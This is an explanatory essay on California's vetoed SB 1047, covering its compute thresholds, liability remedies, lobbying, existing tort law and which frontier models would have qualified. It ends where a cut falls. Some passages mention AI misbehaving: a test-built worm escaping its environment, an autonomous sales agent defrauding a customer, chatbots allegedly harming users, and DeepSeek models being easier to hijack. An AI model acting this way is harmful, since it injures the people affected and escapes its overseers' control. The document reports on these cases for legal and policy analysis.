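# Financial Stakes in California's SB 1047: Developer Liability, Compute Thresholds and Venture Portfolios

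## The bill, its opponents and how to tell a real cost from a symbolic one

California's Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. The state Attorney General could have sued developers who failed to do so. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, after months of lobbying by AI companies, venture capital firms and business associations. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a pared-down version of SB 1047.

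Supporters and opponents of the bill both talked about money. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to its author that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. Teri Olle, who directed one of the groups behind the bill, blamed the veto on a "deep pocketed tech industry" protecting its profit margins, in a statement in the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. Whether financial interests drove the objections is harder to establish and depends on what the bill contained.

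### What the bill required

SB 1047 classified AI models partly by training compute, the total number of additions and multiplications used to train them. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights, the numbers inside it that turn an input into an output, until the outputs improve. Each adjustment takes a great many operations. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a covered model as one whose training both took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A data centre running at 10^20 operations per second, the capacity at which the bill began to regulate computing clusters, would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. It would take longer in practice, since no cluster runs at its theoretical maximum.

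A model could also become covered through fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on additional data. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, created a new covered model and became its developer. Unmodified copies and copies with lesser modifications listed in the bill were covered model derivatives, and the original developer kept some duties over them. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation counts but not the dollar figures, which changed only with inflation.

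SB 1047 defined "critical harm" to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity counted too. The model had to cause the harm or materially enable it, and supplying information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

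Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol, with a redacted copy for the public. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and put safeguards in place. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained. The developer also had to get an independent audit every year from 2026, submit a yearly statement of compliance signed by a senior officer, and report any safety incident within 72 hours. Cloud operators had to identify customers who used enough compute to train a covered model, and employees gained whistleblower protection. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve regulations, and a consortium would plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute if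 the state budgeted for it.

SB 1047 used an old legal standard, reasonable care, which means taking the precautions a reasonable person would take in the circumstances. Failing to take them is negligence if someone is injured as a result. In an ordinary negligence case, the injured party sues for damages to compensate for the loss. SB 1047 let the Attorney General sue for damages and also for a civil penalty, a sum paid to the state for breaking the law, which the bill tied to the cost of the model's training compute. The Attorney General could also seek an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, such as an order to withdraw a model. An injunction has no stated dollar amount, but a company that cannot sell its main product for three months loses revenue. Courts can also grant injunctions before anyone is hurt, and state action at that stage is called pre-harm enforcement.

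### From introduction to veto

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. Senators Roth, Rubio and Stern coauthored it. Its sponsors, which in California means the outside groups that promote a bill, were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth organisation.

SB 1047 went through ten amended versions, five in each house, according to the action log in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. No senator voted against it in committee, and the full Senate passed it 32–1 on 21 May. It met more opposition in the Assembly. The privacy committee approved it 8–0 in June, the judiciary committee 9–1 in July and the appropriations committee 11–3 on 15 August, and the full Assembly passed it 48–16 on 28 August. The Senate accepted the Assembly's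 changes 30–9 the next day.

No votes in the Senate rose from one to nine, even though the August amendments had since softened the bill. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) describes lobbying that peaked only in the summer, after the first Senate vote, which probably explains part of the increase.

SB 1047 went through several versions, so anything written about it is evidence about the version its author had read. In July, critics were still attacking a clause that required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. The official digests in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show that a plain statement to the Attorney General replaced that clause in August.

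In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's scope. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller and more specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed that California should act before a catastrophe. Wiener replied that the message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Wiener was partly right, since covering smaller models would have raised the cost to industry, while covering only high-risk uses would have lowered it. Newsom mentioned the danger of curtailing innovation, but he did not object to the bill's penalties or lawsuits, and he wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors" must be clear and enforceable. His message is therefore weak evidence about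 which provisions worried the companies that had lobbied him.

### Who opposed it and who supported it

The organised opposition began with business associations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for the June hearing, lists nineteen registered opponents, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. No AI developer or venture firm is listed under its own name. Several of the nineteen would never have developed a covered model, including the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association, a trade group for firms that make road works safe. The Chamber's coalition opposed the bill to the end. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) still called it fundamentally flawed on 23 August, the day after the last amendments.

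The companies became more visibly involved over the summer. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* reports that OpenAI, Meta and Google wrote to lawmakers with their concerns. Fortune (2024) reported that by the end of August, OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator had registered lobbyists working on the bill.

Academics and politicians opposed it too. The computer scientists Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist, spoke against it. CalChamber (2024), the Chamber's news service, cited two letters, one from researchers at seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California, and another from the senior Democrat on the House science committee. Nancy Pelosi urged a veto. Li wrote as a Stanford professor but also had a startup, World Labs,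 which had raised $230 million, according to *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024).

The bill's supporters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers in the world, along with the California council of the service employees' union and more than a hundred Hollywood actors and writers. Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains large models, also endorsed it. At least 113 current and former employees of AI companies, including OpenAI and Meta, signed a letter supporting it. The June list of supporters also includes AI startups such as Elicit and two venture firms, Lionheart Ventures and Mythos Ventures.

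Anthropic asked for changes to the bill and got several of them. Its chief executive then wrote that the benefits of the new version probably outweighed the costs, but in its letter to Newsom the company declined to explicitly support or oppose the bill, according to Brice.

### Three kinds of stake

These people and firms stood to lose different things. OpenAI and Anthropic train very large models and keep the weights on servers they control. Customers pay to send questions and receive answers. The bill's duties would have applied directly to such developers, but they can monitor how people use a model, patch it, and switch it off.

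A developer that releases a model's weights gives up control over how the model is used. Anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and fine-tune it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Meta, with its Llama models, was the best-known company to do this on a large scale. It would have faced the same audits and protocols as OpenAI, and it also worried about what strangers might do with the copies. The bill's shutdown duty applied only to copies under the developer's control, but the duty of reasonable care extended to derivatives.

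The bill gave venture investors no duties as investors. A venture firm raises a fund from outside investors such as pension funds and university endowments, buys shares in young private companies, and waits, often for ten years, until a larger company buys them or the shares reach the stock market. It charges a yearly fee, commonly around 2 percent of the fund, and keeps part of the profit, commonly 20 percent. Most of the companies disappoint. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of ten companies, and nine return a total of $70 million while the tenth returns $330 million. The fund has made $300 million, of which the firm keeps $60 million. Without the tenth company, the fund would have lost money. Venture investors therefore worry about anything that might lower the price of their one or two winners, and less about costs to the other companies. Shareholders do not ordinarily answer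 for a company's debts, so the bill would have affected a fund mostly by changing the value of its shares.

Most portfolio companies build products on somebody else's model, and Fortune reported Wiener's argument that the dollar thresholds exempted most smaller startups. Any effect on those companies would have been indirect, such as a higher price for access or a developer's decision not to release an open-weight model.

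### Expected cost

The June committee analysis called the bill's requirements "not onerous". It also quotes the Chamber coalition's view that the bill made AI business "too risky in California". Both descriptions could be accurate for different parties, so it helps to add up the costs for each party separately.

A certain cost is one that a covered developer bears whether or not anything goes wrong, such as the annual audit. A contingent cost falls due only if something happens, such as a penalty after an accident. For any party and any provision, over a given period:

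Expected cost = certain costs + (p₁ × A₁) + (p₂ × A₂) + …

Each p is the probability of a triggering event, and each A is the amount due if that event occurs. For an injunction, A is the revenue lost while the order lasts. In a hypothetical example, a developer pays $2 million a year for auditors and compliance staff and has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an event that would cost it $500 million. Its expected cost is $2.5 million a year, four-fifths of which goes to the auditors and compliance staff.

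A provision is symbolic for a party when this sum is close to zero relative to the party's size, even if the provision matters as a signal or a precedent. Two million dollars a year is a small expense for a company that spends $100 million on one training run. It could put a ten-person startup out of business, though that startup would not have owed the money. The audit would have been a real if modest cost for OpenAI and a symbolic provision for a company that rents OpenAI's model, unless OpenAI passed the cost on. The duty of care over derivatives might have been cheap for a developer that hosts its own model and expensive for one that publishes the weights.

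Most of the disagreement is about the probabilities. Nobody had a record of AI catastrophes to count from, so each p is somebody's belief. An opponent who thought catastrophic AI risk was science fiction should have put the chance of a penalty after a catastrophe near zero, and so objected more to the audits than to the penalties. But a lawsuit starts when an Attorney General thinks a developer was careless, and a developer could reasonably fear that without believing in AI-made bioweapons. Daniel Jeffries, who ran the startup Kentaurus AI, told Goldman that the standards were "written in a frustratingly vague way", and a vague standard does raise the chance of a mistaken suit. He also worried that officials could move the threshold. They could have changed the operation count but not the $100 million floor, so a small startup was very unlikely to become a covered developer.

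An expected value also doesn't distinguish a likely small loss from an unlikely ruinous one. A company may give a small chance of ruin more weight than its expected cost implies, or less, since a bankrupt company cannot pay more than it has.

Even a good estimate of cost would not show why someone supported or opposed the bill. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety is affiliated with one of the sponsors, said venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill "irrespective of its content". If he was right, the objections in their letters should have had little to do with which provisions cost them anything. It is harder to check whether those objections were sincere, because a firm that faced a large cost may also have believed that the bill was bad for the public. The land title insurers opposed the bill though it cost them nothing, perhaps on principle or perhaps because the Chamber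 asked. Musk called his endorsement a "tough call", and xAI would probably have had to pay for audits like its competitors. He may have thought safety was worth the price, or he may have liked the idea of regulating OpenAI, and the amount xAI stood to pay is consistent with either.

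## What the Attorney General could recover, and what existing law already allowed

Most of SB 1047's contingent costs came from section 22606, which listed what the Attorney General could ask a court to award. The final text let the Attorney General sue over any breach of the bill's duties, but the conditions varied considerably by remedy.

| Remedy | Condition | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty on a developer | The breach caused death, bodily harm, property harm or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety | 10% of training compute cost for a first violation, 30% for any later one |
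| Civil penalty on a cluster operator or auditor | A breach of the operator's or auditor's own duties | $50,000, then $100,000, and $10 million in total for related violations |
| Civil penalty for breaking the whistleblower rules | The breach would also violate the Labor Code | The existing Labor Code penalty |
| Damages | A loss to compensate | None |
| Punitive damages | The existing Civil Code test | None in the bill |
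| Injunction or declaration | None stated | The court's discretion |
| Attorney's fees and costs | None stated | None |

A declaration is a ruling on what the law requires, with no order attached. The court could also grant any other relief it thought appropriate. Only the Attorney General could seek these remedies, although an employee who suffered retaliation could ask a court for a temporary order.

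### The penalty

The developer of a model that cost $100 million in compute would have faced a penalty of at most $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, and a judge could award less. Andreessen Horowitz's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), the firm's letter of 2 August to Senator Wiener, called the penalties "massive", which they were not for the cheapest models. The bill based the penalty on the average cloud price of the compute at the time of training. Salaries and data didn't count, and a company that trained on its own cheap chips would have been penalized as though it had rented them.

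The penalty required harm or an imminent threat, but the harm did not have to be a critical harm. Injury to one person was enough if the developer had broken one of the bill's duties and the breach had caused the injury. A developer that skipped its annual audit but endangered nobody owed no penalty. The penalty provision also covered theft of property, so on a literal reading, a developer whose poor security allowed someone to steal its model's weights could have owed 10 percent of the model's compute cost.

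The bill did not explain how to count violations. Suppose a developer had weak security, ignored its own protocol and released a model without proper safeguards, and all three failures contributed to one accident. If each failure were a separate violation, and every one after the first counted as "subsequent", the maximum penalty for a $100 million model would be $70 million. A court might well have decided that a violation is "subsequent" only if it follows a judgment on an earlier one. But the bill capped the total penalty for related violations by cluster operators and auditors and set no such cap for developers, which gives the higher figure some support.

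The base is also uncertain when the covered model is a fine-tune. Say one company spends $100 million on compute to train a model, and another spends just over $10 million fine-tuning it, using enough operations to create a new covered model. Section 22606 based the penalty on the compute "used to train the covered model". The second company's maximum penalty for a first violation is about $1 million if that means only the fine-tuning, and about $11 million if it includes the original training too.

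The definitions favour the smaller figure. They make the second company a developer because it "performs the initial training" of the new model, and its part of that training is the fine-tuning. It could also calculate the smaller figure from its own bills, whereas the first company may never have published its costs. However, the bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting an already trained model, and most of the danger comes from the earlier training. The smaller figure still seems more likely, so the lowest ceiling on a developer's penalty was probably $1 million rather than $10 million.

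The penalties for auditors were carelessly drafted. The text tied the $50,000 and $100,000 amounts to the section on computing clusters, even though the same sentence covered auditors. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) read the amounts as applying to both, which must have been the intention. The sentence also penalized auditors for violating a paragraph that covered the developer's duty to publish the audit report. The ban on misrepresentations by auditors was in the next paragraph, so someone had probably renumbered the list without updating the reference. Neither error made much difference to the sums at stake. Even the $10 million aggregate cap was negligible for a cloud company the size of Amazon, though it could have put a small audit firm out of business.

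### Damages and fees

Damages could have been far larger than the penalties. A cyberattack could count as a critical harm if it caused $500 million in damage, which is fifty times the first-violation penalty for a $100 million model. A 10 percent penalty would reach that amount only if the model had cost $5 billion in compute. The bill did not cap damages, but a developer's assets would have limited what it could pay. van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that liability gives a company no financial reason to avoid losses beyond that limit.

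Penalties would have gone into an existing state fund for law enforcement, but the final text did not specify who would receive damages. The March version provided for damages to "persons aggrieved", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for its April hearing. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to the amended bill, describes damages as a way to redress harm from violations. Presumably the Attorney General would have collected them for the victims.

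Victims could also have sued, since the bill preserved all existing remedies. But courts do not normally compensate the same loss twice, so a developer already facing $500 million in private claims would not have faced $1 billion because of SB 1047. The bill mostly changed the likelihood that a developer would have to pay, with little effect on the amount.

Punitive damages are awarded on top of compensation, to punish a defendant and deter others. SB 1047 kept the Civil Code's existing test for them, which requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, so ordinary carelessness is not enough. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, an essay in favour of stronger liability, treats the limited availability of punitive damages as one of the two main defects of current law.

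Each side in an American lawsuit usually pays its own lawyers, so letting the Attorney General recover legal fees was a significant addition. The fees would have been tiny next to a $500 million award, but they might have been the only money the developer paid in a suit over a missing audit where nobody had suffered a loss.

### Injunctions

The March version of the bill had allowed injunctions only in response to harm or an imminent threat, but the final text did not require harm. Because the bill prohibited unreasonably risky releases, the Attorney General could have asked a court to stop a release before any customer had used the model. The judge would have had to decide from test results and expert testimony whether the risk was unreasonable. Injunctions could also have been much milder, such as an order to hire an auditor or publish a protocol.

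Andreessen Horowitz warned that startups relying on a covered model might suddenly lose access if the Attorney General ordered the developer to shut it down. Only a court could have given that order, but the warning is otherwise fair. A shutdown was one of the few ways section 22606 could have hurt companies that had no duties under the bill. The firm also objected that injunctions could require the deletion of a model. The final text of section 22606 no longer mentioned deletion, although a judge might have been able to order it under the catch-all provision.

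### How a court would have judged reasonable care

A developer that had taken reasonable care had a good defense to most of these claims. The bill listed four considerations that a court should weigh: the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol, how closely the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of comparably powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated, documented and managed the risk of critical harm. All four were "relevant but not conclusive", so the quality of a protocol would not decide a case by itself.

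Comparing developers with one another means that the standard changes with industry practice. If three laboratories start testing whether their models could help someone make bioweapons, a fourth that does not will look careless, even if nobody ran such tests a year earlier. Ordinary negligence law works in a similar way. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. The comparison also gave developers a reason not to write weak protocols. Because they had to implement their protocols as written, a cautious lawyer might have advised a client to promise very little, but such a protocol would have compared badly with those of other developers.

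SB 1047 addressed a known weakness of negligence law by crediting developers for investigating risks. A company that studies how its model could hurt people creates documents that a plaintiff can later show a jury, so its lawyers may prefer that it not investigate. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggested that legislatures could require companies to investigate, or count the investigation in their favour. The bill did both, and it also required developers to keep detailed test records, pay for audits, and publish redacted audit reports that included any noncompliance the auditor found. These documents would have provided better evidence of a developer's care or its failings.

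### Contracts and corporate structure

Section 22606 voided any contract term that waived liability for a violation of the bill, or that shifted this liability to someone in exchange for access to the developer's products. A developer could not, for example, have sold access to its model on condition that customers paid any penalty it incurred. This protected startups that build on other companies' models, because they have little power to negotiate. The ban applied only to liability under SB 1047, so developers could still have limited their ordinary commercial liability in their terms of service, as software companies commonly do. It also doesn't seem to have prevented them from buying insurance, because an insurer takes on a risk in exchange for a premium, not for access to a model.

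A company might also try to avoid payment by putting a dangerous model in a subsidiary that owns nothing else. A court could then award $500 million against the subsidiary, and the state would collect almost none of it. SB 1047 required courts to disregard corporate formalities in such cases and hold the "affiliated entities" jointly and severally liable, so the state could collect the full sum from any of them. The court first had to find that these entities had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to limit or avoid liability, and that the structure would frustrate recovery.

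The bill did not define "affiliated entities". California's Corporations Code defines a corporation's affiliates by control: a parent, a subsidiary, or a company under the same owner. A venture fund with 15 percent of the shares and one board seat does not ordinarily control a company, so it would ordinarily be an affiliate only in a looser sense of the word. Even if an investor did control a developer, the clause would have applied only if the investor had helped design the corporate structure for the purpose of escaping liability. The investor most likely to meet that test was a majority owner that had the developer move its model into an empty subsidiary shortly before release, and the clause was a real risk for such an owner.

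California courts could already disregard a company's separate legal identity when its owners used it as a shell and respecting that separation would be unjust. SB 1047 instructed judges to do so when the bill's two conditions were met, but only as far as existing law allowed. An ordinary venture fund with a minority stake faced almost no risk of having to pay under this clause.

### What developers already owed

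A tort is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. Negligence is the most general tort, and AI developers can be liable for it without a special statute. California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause by a lack of ordinary care. A plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a loss the law recognises. California courts presume that the duty exists when the loss is physical harm to a person or property, as the state Supreme Court explained in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (Cuéllar, 2019). A court may still make an exception after considering factors such as how foreseeable the harm was, how closely the defendant's conduct was connected to it, and whether insurance was available.

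Much of the scholarship on how these rules apply to large AI models comes from Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale. He was the first author of RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a primer for developers and policymakers on liability when models cause large-scale harm or people use them to cause it. In May 2024, while SB 1047 was before the legislature, he, van der Merwe and Anderljung concluded in the Lawfare article that developers already had considerable exposure. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* also starts from the position that tort liability applies unless a law says otherwise, and that no law shields software in general.

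van der Merwe and colleagues describe a company whose researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, as a test of its abilities. The worm escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. In another of their examples, a company releases a model without carefully evaluating how people might misuse it, and a criminal uses it to build a worm. They thought it plausible that existing law would make the developer liable in both cases.

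The misuse case is much less certain. A developer can argue that the criminal's act was unforeseeable and that this act, rather than the model's release, legally caused the damage. States have answered similar questions about gun manufacturers differently. AI companies have weakened this defence by publicly acknowledging that misuse is possible. The plaintiff must also trace the harm to a particular model, which may be impossible if, for example, the victim of a hacked bank account never learns that a model was involved.

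Product liability could expose developers further. Some of its rules impose strict liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, favours this approach because it looks at defects in the product instead of the developer's often opaque practices. But an AI model may not legally count as a product. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law on whether software does, and the most common answer was that it doesn't unless it is part of a physical product.

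Two years later, Ramakrishnan still found in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that no state court had clearly resolved the question, and that negligence remained the only kind of tort liability that clearly applied to AI developers. He also argued that product liability would miss important cases, including stolen weights, models a company uses only internally, and many open-weight releases.

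Strict liability also applies to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a city. Courts rarely add to that list. If they added the development of powerful models, developers would face a harsher standard than SB 1047's duty of care, because reasonable care would no longer be a defence.

Private plaintiffs have since begun to use existing law. Ramakrishnan lists a suit against Character Technologies in a Florida federal court, which declined to dismiss the case in 2025. The parties agreed to settle it in January 2026, along with four related cases. He also lists seven suits filed against OpenAI in California on 6 November 2025. Many of the cases concern harm that chatbots allegedly did to individual users, including suicides, so they offer little evidence of how a court would handle a cyberattack on a power grid. They do show that injured people can take an AI developer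 to court without a law like SB 1047. AB 316, which the California legislature passed in 2025, prevents defendants from escaping civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

### Whether the liability was new

Andreessen Horowitz and Wiener disagreed about how much liability developers already faced under existing law. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, wrote on 1 July that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer, whatever the model had cost to train. He called the bill's liability "profoundly smaller and more narrow" than existing law. The firm replied in August that SB 1047 "creates new civil liability". It argued that existing liability was limited because contracts between developers and users govern most software use, citing Sheen v. Wells Fargo.

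Kwang Sheen had two loans from Wells Fargo, secured by his house. He fell behind and applied to change the terms, but the bank never answered. It later sold one of the debts, and the new owner foreclosed on the house. Sheen sued the bank for negligence in handling his applications. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo Bank*, Cantil-Sakauye (2022) wrote for the California Supreme Court that the bank owed him no duty of care in handling them. The court relied on the economic loss rule, under which a person generally cannot recover in negligence for a financial loss that comes without injury or property damage.

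The letter quoted the court as saying that the rule bars such claims "in deference to a contract", but left out the words that follow, "between litigating parties". The omission matters because Sheen had a contract with the bank he was suing. If a criminal used a model to attack a city's water supply, the people who fell ill would have no contract with the model's developer, and the developer's agreement with the criminal would not bind them. Their losses also would not be purely financial. The rule in Sheen doesn't protect a developer against claims for death, injury or damaged property, which account for most of what SB 1047 defined as critical harm.

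The firm could have made a better case from the gas leak decision. In 2015 a storage facility near Los Angeles began to leak, and about 100,000 tons of natural gas escaped over four months. Some 15,000 people had to move out, and local businesses lost customers. The businesses had no contract with the gas company, but the court still refused to let them recover lost income. Cuéllar wrote that liability for purely economic loss is the exception, because courts would otherwise struggle to limit who could claim.

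The same would apply to a cyberattack on a power grid. Under existing law, the owner of a ruined transformer could sue a negligent developer, but a restaurant that lost a week of business generally could not. SB 1047 allowed the Attorney General to recover "monetary damages" and did not exclude financial losses. If a court had read that phrase to cover the restaurant's loss, developers would have owed money that existing law did not require them to pay. But the court might equally have assumed that the legislature meant to keep the existing rule, since the bill did not mention it.

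Existing law may also have a gap for large-scale theft. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that malfunctions because of its developer's negligence and defrauds a customer. He thinks the customer would have no claim against the developer under current negligence law. SB 1047, however, counted large enough "property loss" from a model's autonomous crimes as critical harm, so the Attorney General could have pursued a developer over an enormous automated fraud even if the victims had no negligence claim. The law here is unsettled, and in 2024 Ramakrishnan and his co-authors had thought a developer might be liable if its model hacked into bank accounts.

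Wiener was right that existing liability was broader, since it covered every model and any injured person could sue, but the bill still added a narrower liability to it. He also described the bill too favourably when he wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer had neglected its safety duties and "if a catastrophe then occurs". Even the March version had allowed a suit over an imminent threat, and the final version allowed an injunction without a catastrophe or an imminent threat. His letter was a sound answer to people who said that AI developers had been free of liability until then, but Andreessen Horowitz was not quite saying that.

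Developers would have to pay for audits, protocols and cybersecurity whether or not anyone sued them, though the firm counted these costs as an expansion of liability. The firm's complaint that the industry lacked agreed measures of AI safety is more relevant, because a developer that cannot tell what a court will demand may spend too much or avoid the business. Negligence law already created that uncertainty. SB 1047 reduced it a little by listing the four considerations, but it also gave the state more occasions to test a developer's judgment.

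### What the bill added

The bill's largest change was to who could sue and when. Under negligence law, a plaintiff must have suffered a loss, link it to the developer and pay for years of litigation. Claims are especially hard to organise when thousands of people in several states have each lost a little. Under the bill, the Attorney General could have sued without having been harmed, and could have demanded unredacted protocols and audit reports without first filing a suit. The office already had some general powers, such as suing over unlawful business practices, but no statute set out what a developer had to do to prevent a catastrophe.

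SB 1047 would have put those duties in writing. In an ordinary case, the plaintiff usually needs experts to explain what a reasonable developer would have done. Under the bill, the state could have compared a developer's conduct with the developer's own protocol. Private plaintiffs could not have sued under the bill, but a person injured in an AI-assisted attack could have cited the developer's breach of SB 1047 in an ordinary negligence suit. Courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence when the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

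A rough calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much these changes might cost a developer. Suppose the developer's carelessness has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $500 million of damage. Suppose also that victims would recover the full amount half the time under existing law, and 70 percent of the time with state enforcement and written duties. The expected extra damages are 0.001 × 0.2 × $500 million, or $100,000 a year. A $10 million penalty in the same 70 percent of cases adds 0.001 × 0.7 × $10 million, or $7,000 a year.

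Suppose an injunction would take the developer's main model off the market for a month and cost it $100 million in revenue. If the chance of such an injunction is more than roughly one in a thousand a year, the expected loss from it exceeds that from the extra damages and the penalty combined. This estimate is crude and leaves out the risk of bankruptcy, but unlike the damages, an injunction did not require an accident first.

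## Which models the thresholds covered and what compliance would have cost

SB 1047 would have imposed costs, from the yearly audit to the risk of an injunction, only on developers that had trained a covered model. Probably no developer had trained one when the legislature passed the bill in August 2024.

### Operations and dollars

Which of the two conditions for coverage, 10^26 operations or $100 million of compute, was harder to meet depended on the speed and price of the chips. In 2024 many developers trained on Nvidia's H100, which can in theory perform about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second is more realistic. The time one chip would need is

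10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds,

or about 69 million hours. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that comes to $139 million. Fifty thousand chips would finish the job in about eight weeks.

At $2 an hour, the operation count was the harder condition to meet, because $100 million bought only about 7.2 × 10^25 operations. Below $1.44 an hour, the dollar condition was harder to meet. At $1 an hour, 10^26 operations would cost $69 million, and a developer could use up to 1.44 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. Faster chips have the same effect as lower rental prices. A newer chip might rent for $3 an hour but perform 10^15 useful operations per second, which would cut the cost of 10^26 operations to $83 million.

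Costs may have fallen that far by 2025. *SB 53 FAQs*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports expert estimates that such a run would cost in the high tens of millions of dollars. The experts based their estimates on the prices of chips, energy and data centre construction. SB 1047 used cloud prices, which include the cloud company's profit, so the cost under the bill would have been somewhat higher. The bill also let the developer reasonably assess the cost itself, using prices when training began, so a developer whose run cost about $100 million had some room to conclude that the bill did not apply.

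Under the final text, a company that fine-tuned a covered model would have become the developer of a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. In 2024, that much computing would have cost about $42 million at $2 an hour per chip. The $10 million floor would have mattered only if chips had rented for less than 48 cents an hour.

### Which models qualified

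Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates the compute used to train large models. Its highest figure for a model released by the summer of 2024 is 5 × 10^25 operations, about half the threshold, for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and OpenAI's GPT-4o come next at 3.8 × 10^25, followed by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 3.6 × 10^25.

The figure for Llama is fairly precise because Meta published the model's size and the amount of training data. For several other models, Epoch AI inferred compute from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tried it on models whose compute it knew. If the estimates were too low by that much, Gemini 1.0 Ultra would be just over 10^26, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would still be below it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was probably right in June 2024 when it described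 the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models* calculated that the largest models would pass the threshold of 10^26 operations during 2024 if compute kept growing fourfold each year. The first model Epoch identified above the threshold was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, at 4.6 × 10^26. Epoch put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 but called that estimate speculative, with a plausible range from half to twice the threshold. It put OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at only 6.4 × 10^25. *SB 53 FAQs*, however, lists OpenAI and xAI as the two developers publicly known to have passed 10^26.

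In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, as the largest known training run. That is barely more than Grok-3, even though Epoch finds that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Part of the explanation may be that companies changed how they use their compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes them putting much of it into experiments and more efficient training methods. Developers also seldom publish how much compute a run used, so larger runs may have taken place without outsiders knowing.

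The leading companies certainly have enough computing capacity to train a model with 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre, Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, it could perform 10^26 operations in about four days. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the capacity of five top developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. By late 2026, SB 1047 would almost certainly have covered xAI, very probably OpenAI and Anthropic, and probably Google and Meta.

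Counts of the companies covered by a later law are similar. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both kept the 10^26 figure but define a large developer by annual revenue above $500 million instead of by training cost. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts five to eight companies under SB 53 and adds Microsoft to the list of likely ones. It also states that no current model reaches 10^26 operations, which appears to conflict with Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3.

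SB 1047 would probably not have covered the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that DeepSeek's latest models fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations, although US government tests found them far easier to hijack than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This supports Newsom's objection that smaller models could also be dangerous.

### The penalties in dollars

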